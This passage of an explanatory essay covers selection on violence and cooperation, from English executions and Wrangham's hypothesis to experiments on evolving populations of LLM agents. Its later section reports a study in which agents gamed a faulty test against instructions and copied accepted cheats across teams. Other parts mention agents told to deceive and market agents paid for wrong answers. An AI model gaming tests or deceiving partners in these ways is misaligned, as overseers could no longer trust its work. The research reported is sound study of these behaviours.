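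*Genetic Selection After the Black Death* covers a more suitable period, with genomes from 269 people in medieval Cambridge, but it tests for genetic changes related to education and extraversion. A similar study of aggression would probably be too small to detect the effect of executions. If a genetic score captured 5 percent of the variation in violence, twenty generations of perfectly targeted executions of men would lower the average score by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations. With 269 people divided equally between the start and end of the period, the standard error would be about 0.12, which is larger than the effect.

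### Executions in much earlier groups

The primatologist Richard Wrangham makes a similar claim about a far longer period. His execution hypothesis holds that men in early human groups conspired to kill bullies who tried to dominate them, and that over some 300,000 years this selected against reactive aggression, the impulsive response to a threat or insult. In his account, it did not select against planned violence, which the executioners needed. Wrangham thinks the process resembled animal domestication and explains why humans differ anatomically from earlier human species in some of the same ways that dogs differ from wolves.

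Three hundred thousand years, or about 12,000 generations, is enough time for this hypothesis. If heritability is one half and selection acts only on men, killing the most violent man in every 800 would lower the average tendency to violence by 0.001 standard deviations per generation, or a whole standard deviation in 25,000 years. New mutations would have to keep supplying variation for the decline to continue that long.

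But so much time also makes rival explanations more plausible, because any small, steady disadvantage for aggressive men would have had the same result. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) reviews nine proposals, including competition between groups and women's choice of gentler partners. Wrangham argues that a good explanation must account for why the change happened in *Homo sapiens* but in no other human species.

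Wrangham accepts that it is impossible to calculate how often early groups executed people. Research Outreach cites a figure of up to 10–20 percent of adults over extended periods, but records from recent hunter-gatherers cannot establish the rate in the distant past. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* discusses 22 killings among the !Kung of southern Africa before outside authorities imposed their laws. In four of them, the community seems to have approved the killing of a disruptive or violent person. Many of the others had no clear pattern, so most of this violence may not have selected against aggression.

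Bonobos are another difficulty. In a review of Wrangham's book, *How Early Humans Handled Aggression*, Konner (2019) points out that bonobos live almost without violence, although they are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Wrangham regards them as self-domesticated too, yet they are not known to execute each other. So a species can become gentler without executions, even if executions mattered for humans. Times Higher Education's *The Goodness Paradox* is sceptical that execution, more than language, art or religion, made us human.

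### Violence is not dishonesty

Even if executions did make men less violent, they may not have made them more trustworthy, because a man who starts fights when insulted may still repay his debts, and a swindler may never hit anyone. The selection Wrangham proposes could even favour some kinds of defector, since a man who cheats quietly is less likely to provoke a coalition against him than one who bullies openly.

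English courts did execute people for dishonesty. The 1735 book includes seven forgers as well as the 37 thieves, and executing such people might have reduced the share of defectors if their dishonesty was heritable. But Frost and Harpending infer the change in disposition from homicide, and we can't tell from a falling murder rate whether the English also became less likely to cheat someone who trusted them.

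## Populations of AI agents under selection

Researchers can rerun a population of AI agents many times and switch selection off in some of the runs, which they can't do with historical cases such as hanging in England. Each agent in these experiments combines a language model (a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text) with a prompt (the written instructions it works from).

Selection can act on several parts of an agent. People may copy a successful agent's prompt or its strategy for a particular task, or switch to the model it runs on. In all the experiments below, selection changes how many agents use each model, prompt or strategy, but the models stay as their developers released them.

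### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which twelve agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents are paired, and one member of each pair decides how much to give up, while the other receives double that amount. Two agents never meet twice, so a donor can't expect its partner to return the favour. But the donor sees how much its partner gave in the previous round, and part of the chain of gifts before that, so it can refuse to help stingy agents.

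After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own versions and join the next game. Vallinder and Hughes continued this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Cooperation generally rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in every run with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then collapsed.

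Even Claude's agents failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. They gave away 44 and 47 percent of their resources in the first generation of those runs, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there is a threshold of initial generosity, like the tipping point for reciprocators. With only five runs, the evidence is weak. Even if initial generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would be the two least generous one time in ten.

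It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection, because new agents rewrite the survivors' strategies and a model may tend to make them more generous each time. For example, if a population gives 50 percent on average, its six survivors give 52 percent and the six newcomers give 56 percent, then the new average is 54 percent and selection accounts for only half of the rise. If the survivors gave 50 percent and the newcomers 58, the average would also be 54, without any selection for generosity. In Claude's best run, newcomers were often more generous than survivors, while in GPT-4o's best run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out rewriting as an explanation for the change.

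### A market with selection switched off

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by adding a population in which success made no difference. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

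In the two market versions, an agent started with a balance of 1,000 and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not fine wrong answers but charged 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. Bankrupt agents left the market. To replace each one, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

Agents in the control population had no balances. In each round, two agents chosen at random left, and the model replaced them by rewriting the prompts of other randomly chosen agents. Any consistent trend in this population must come from the rewriting. The table shows averages over ten runs.

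| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market with fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection. The control's rise is not statistically significant and could be chance. If it is real, rewriting prompts might explain up to half of the improvement in the market with fines. The true share is probably smaller, because that market replaced fewer than one agent per round, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times than the control's. In the market that charged per token, selection more than cancelled any gain from rewriting and left accuracy 57 points below the control.

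An agent in that market broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent lost about 209 per round at first and still lost 60 at the end, so agents that worked through the problem in writing soon went bankrupt. Surviving prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from one founder.

The agents took payment for wrong answers, though no prompt told them to cheat. They could not have planned this, because nobody told them the rules of their market or whether their answers were right. Selection favoured cheap answers, and this model's cheap answers were usually wrong. The task was arithmetic, but the result resembles a trust game in which customers never check what they have bought.

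### Users who copy each other's assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games for them. Each user picked one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and either a selfish or a collective attitude. The models had already written 512 strategies for each attitude and game, first in words and then as code, and each assistant played one of them.

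The assistants play in groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, all contributions are doubled and divided equally among the group. In the collective-risk game, each contributor gives up 1 regardless of the outcome, and everyone gains 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, assistants harvest a shared resource, and those who take a double share run it down.

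After four games, each user looks at another user at random and may switch to that person's model and attitude. If the other person's payoff is higher by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of switching is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A user therefore has a 52.5 percent chance of copying someone who did 0.1 better and a 47.5 percent chance of copying someone who did 0.1 worse. This small bias adds up over 2,000 generations. Users also occasionally change their model or attitude at random.

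The table shows the average end state of 100 simulations. Welfare is 0 percent if the group's total payoff is the lowest possible and 100 percent if it is the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

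Without selection, random changes would leave half of the users collective on average. Selection strongly favoured selfish users in all three games when groups had 64 members, but only in the collective-risk game when groups had four.

Willis and colleagues think that selection between groups, as among Muir's hens, protected cooperation in small groups. If half of all users are collective, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only collective users, while a random group of 64 almost never does. But a cooperator also gives up more in a larger group. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of what she puts in when the group has four members, and only about 3 percent when it has 64. The simulations don't show how much each effect matters.

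Banning selfish assistants once would probably not help the large groups for long. If all 64 members contribute, each earns 2 per round. A newcomer who contributes nothing earns 2.97 while the others earn 1.97. Most collective strategies keep contributing when only one other player has stopped. Random changes would produce about one such newcomer per generation among the 512 users.

### Copying whole models

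Users who want better results may switch models. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated which of five commercial models would spread through such switching in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. Every round, each player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total is below 120, a disaster wipes out everything the players have kept, with a known probability. Each player's fair share is 2 units per round.

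Huynh and colleagues measured what each model earned in groups of its own copies and in groups mixed with each other model. They assumed that agents tend to adopt the models of agents who earn more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. With a 90 percent risk of disaster, groups reached the target in 47 percent of games under this selection, compared with 76 percent when the model was chosen at random.

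In a population of 30 agents that formed random groups, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50 or 90 percent. This model almost always paid exactly its fair share. At a risk of 10 percent, Qwen3-235B won in both populations.

The size of the population matters because it affects whom agents can copy. Suppose five members pay 20 each and the sixth skips the last round and pays 18. The pool is 118, so it misses the target. With a 90 percent risk, the sixth member can expect to keep 2.2 and the others 2 each. He does better than everyone else in his group, but members of a group in which all six pay 20 keep 20 each. Agents who see only their own group will copy him, while agents who also see other groups can copy members who did much better.

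Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved towards defection when individual agents competed but remained cooperative when groups competed.

### Aggressive and cooperative agents in pairs

Cooperation does much better in games between two players. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared four models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using Axelrod's payoffs and the method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Each model wrote and coded 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Twelve agents, each assigned one of these three types, then played each other, drawing a strategy of their own type for each match.

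At each step, one agent copies itself, and the copy replaces another agent. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. This continues until only one attitude is left. Without selection, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its share of the starting population. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won in 500 runs, with and without a 10 percent chance that each move would be switched to its opposite.

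| Model, standard prompt | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Selection worked against aggressive agents even when they started out as the majority. Errors removed much of the other agents' advantage, presumably because many cooperative strategies, such as tit for tat, retaliate. Cooperative and neutral agents behaved almost alike, so which of them won depended largely on chance.

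Welfare depended heavily on whether the population ended up cooperative or aggressive. With GPT-5.4 Mini, two cooperative agents playing each other earned 3 points each per round, while two aggressive agents earned about 1 each. An aggressive agent paired with a cooperative one earned only 1.08, because its partner soon stopped cooperating.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more effective aggressive strategies. Without errors, these strategies won 24 percent of runs that started with an even mix and 65 percent of runs that started with an aggressive majority. The payoffs imply that in a population of only aggressive and cooperative agents, the cooperative ones would do better only if they made up more than 28 percent. With the standard prompt, cooperative agents did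 better at any mix.

These results don't show that one company trains more cooperative models than another. Each model coded its own strategies, so differences in programming skill may have affected the outcomes. Google's two models also differed considerably from each other.

Cooperation probably does better in pairs because an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the partner who cheated it. The assistants in the 512-user simulations saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They could not withhold a contribution from a free rider without also hurting the cooperators in their group.

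### Programs that read each other

AI agents may be able to tell whether a partner is cooperative by reading its code. In a game where each program can read the other's code before moving, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can cooperate even in a single round. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can read such programs. The models were given code for 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies, with comments and telling class names removed, and asked whether each strategy would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88 percent of them.

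Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then gave agents running the model Kimi-K2 one of three goals: to maximise their own payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. The agents wrote programs for a series of ten matches and could rewrite them after reading their opponent's previous program. The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to find out which goals would spread.

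The repeated prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one, and which one emerged depended on the starting mix. In the second game, played on a grid, an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. Agents that maximised their own payoff took over this game from any starting mix of the three types. They eventually eliminated the cooperative agents, even though every type generally scored highest with a cooperative partner.

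Transparency may not explain the cooperative outcome. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match, then relied increasingly on past behaviour. The payoffs also come from only one model and ten series per pairing, and the calculation did not control for chance.

### A fishery with altruistic or selfish founders

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) varied the starting mix of altruistic and selfish agents in a shared fishery. Altruistic agents began with a rule such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with a rule such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Agents could learn from more successful peers, punish each other and vote on a common rule. A run ended when the fish were nearly gone, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

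Fish multiplied slowly in one version of the lake and quickly in the other. If the lake can hold 1,000 fish, agents can sustainably catch at most 50 per round in the slow version and 150 in the fast one.

The choice of model affected how long populations lasted more than the starting mix did. In the fast lake, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation and the starting mix for 2 percent. In the slow lake, the figures were 6 and 2 percent, and the overall effect of the starting mix could have been due to chance. Populations of larger models lasted longer there when they started out altruistic, while populations of smaller models soon collapsed either way. In the fast lake, altruistic agents running on smaller models sometimes caught so few fish that they starved.

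Learning from successful peers helped little. Populations that could learn from peers but not vote lasted 18 rounds on average, compared with 16 for those that could do neither. Those that could only vote on a common rule lasted 27 rounds, or 38 if they started out selfish. An agent that has just caught a lot of fish may be a bad example to copy, because the damage to the stock comes later.

This experiment has no final mix of types to compare with the other experiments, because its agents revised their rules in their own words instead of switching between two fixed attitudes.

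### Cheating that spreads by example

Behaviour can also spread without any agent being replaced. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. An honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

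When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' work. Among agents who saw a cheat in the record that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the share of cheats from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

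Some AI agents copied cheats that had been rejected, perhaps because the cheats still showed them how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents with no example to copy also cheated more when they knew cheating would be approved. Of 68 such agents, 30 cheated after learning that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that information.

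Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents who cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Across all the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

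This is imitation without selection, because no agent dropped out or multiplied and the models never changed. The cheating also depended heavily on what an agent had just read. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents solved two problems in one conversation. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

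Removing the cheating agents from a team might therefore achieve little if their work stayed in the record. Early warnings worked better. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Does a prompt create a type?

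In the simulations with coded strategies, "selfish" and "collective" still work as types, even though a type is a lasting disposition and a prompt can be replaced in a second. An assistant's code doesn't change during a game, and other users can copy the attitude. But the same word produces different behaviour in different models. Willis and colleagues tested the strategies in every possible situation in a short game for four players. In the public goods game, collective strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

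Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude. In the common-pool game, strategies for a "collective" player resembled the selfish ones more than those for an "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial" player, whichever model wrote them. A population's share of collective users therefore doesn't reliably indicate its welfare. When the researchers made users imitate success more strongly in small common-pool groups, the collective share fell but welfare rose, because more users chose Gemini, whose selfish strategies did little damage in those groups.

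The language of the prompt may also affect cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026), 50 GPT-4o agents with prompts in English, French or Hindi evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation survived in all three languages, but its stability depended on the language and on who played with whom.

Cooperative behaviour without such labels can be equally superficial. Four of the five models in Huynh and colleagues' game contributed even when there was no risk of disaster, so giving helped nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 units on average in that case, but 0.3 after Huynh and colleagues rewrote the prompt in neutral terms and told the model that only its own cash mattered. Under the same instructions, it still gave 19.8 when the risk was 10 percent, although giving nothing would have left the group better off on average.

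An agent's type may be better defined by its trained model than by its prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 agents resisted examples that nearly every GPT-5.6 Luna agent followed, and the fishery's survival depended more on the model than on whether the agents started out selfish. But none of these experiments shows that a model would behave the same way in every kind of task.

### What the games leave out

Most of these games don't let agents negotiate, choose partners, check records or rely on contracts, though real agents may be able to. The experiments with people suggest such options can change which type does better. Most of the populations also ran on a single model, but in practice agents from many companies will meet. Willis and colleagues note that their simulated users have no brand loyalty and can switch assistants for free, so real users would probably copy each other less readily.

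Language models' training data also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may play tit for tat because it is famous, without having any general tendency to reciprocate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found a stable cooperative population in that game but not in the less familiar coin game. This is consistent with that explanation, though the two games also differ in other ways.

The biggest omission is probably the developer. In the simulations, a successful model or prompt spreads from user to user, but a company can change the behaviour of millions of agents with a single update. It may also train its next model on the work of earlier agents. If that work includes cheats that an automatic check accepted, the new model could learn the habit of cheating. In Vaid's networks, that habit disappeared with the next task, and Vaid leaves open whether training would make it last.
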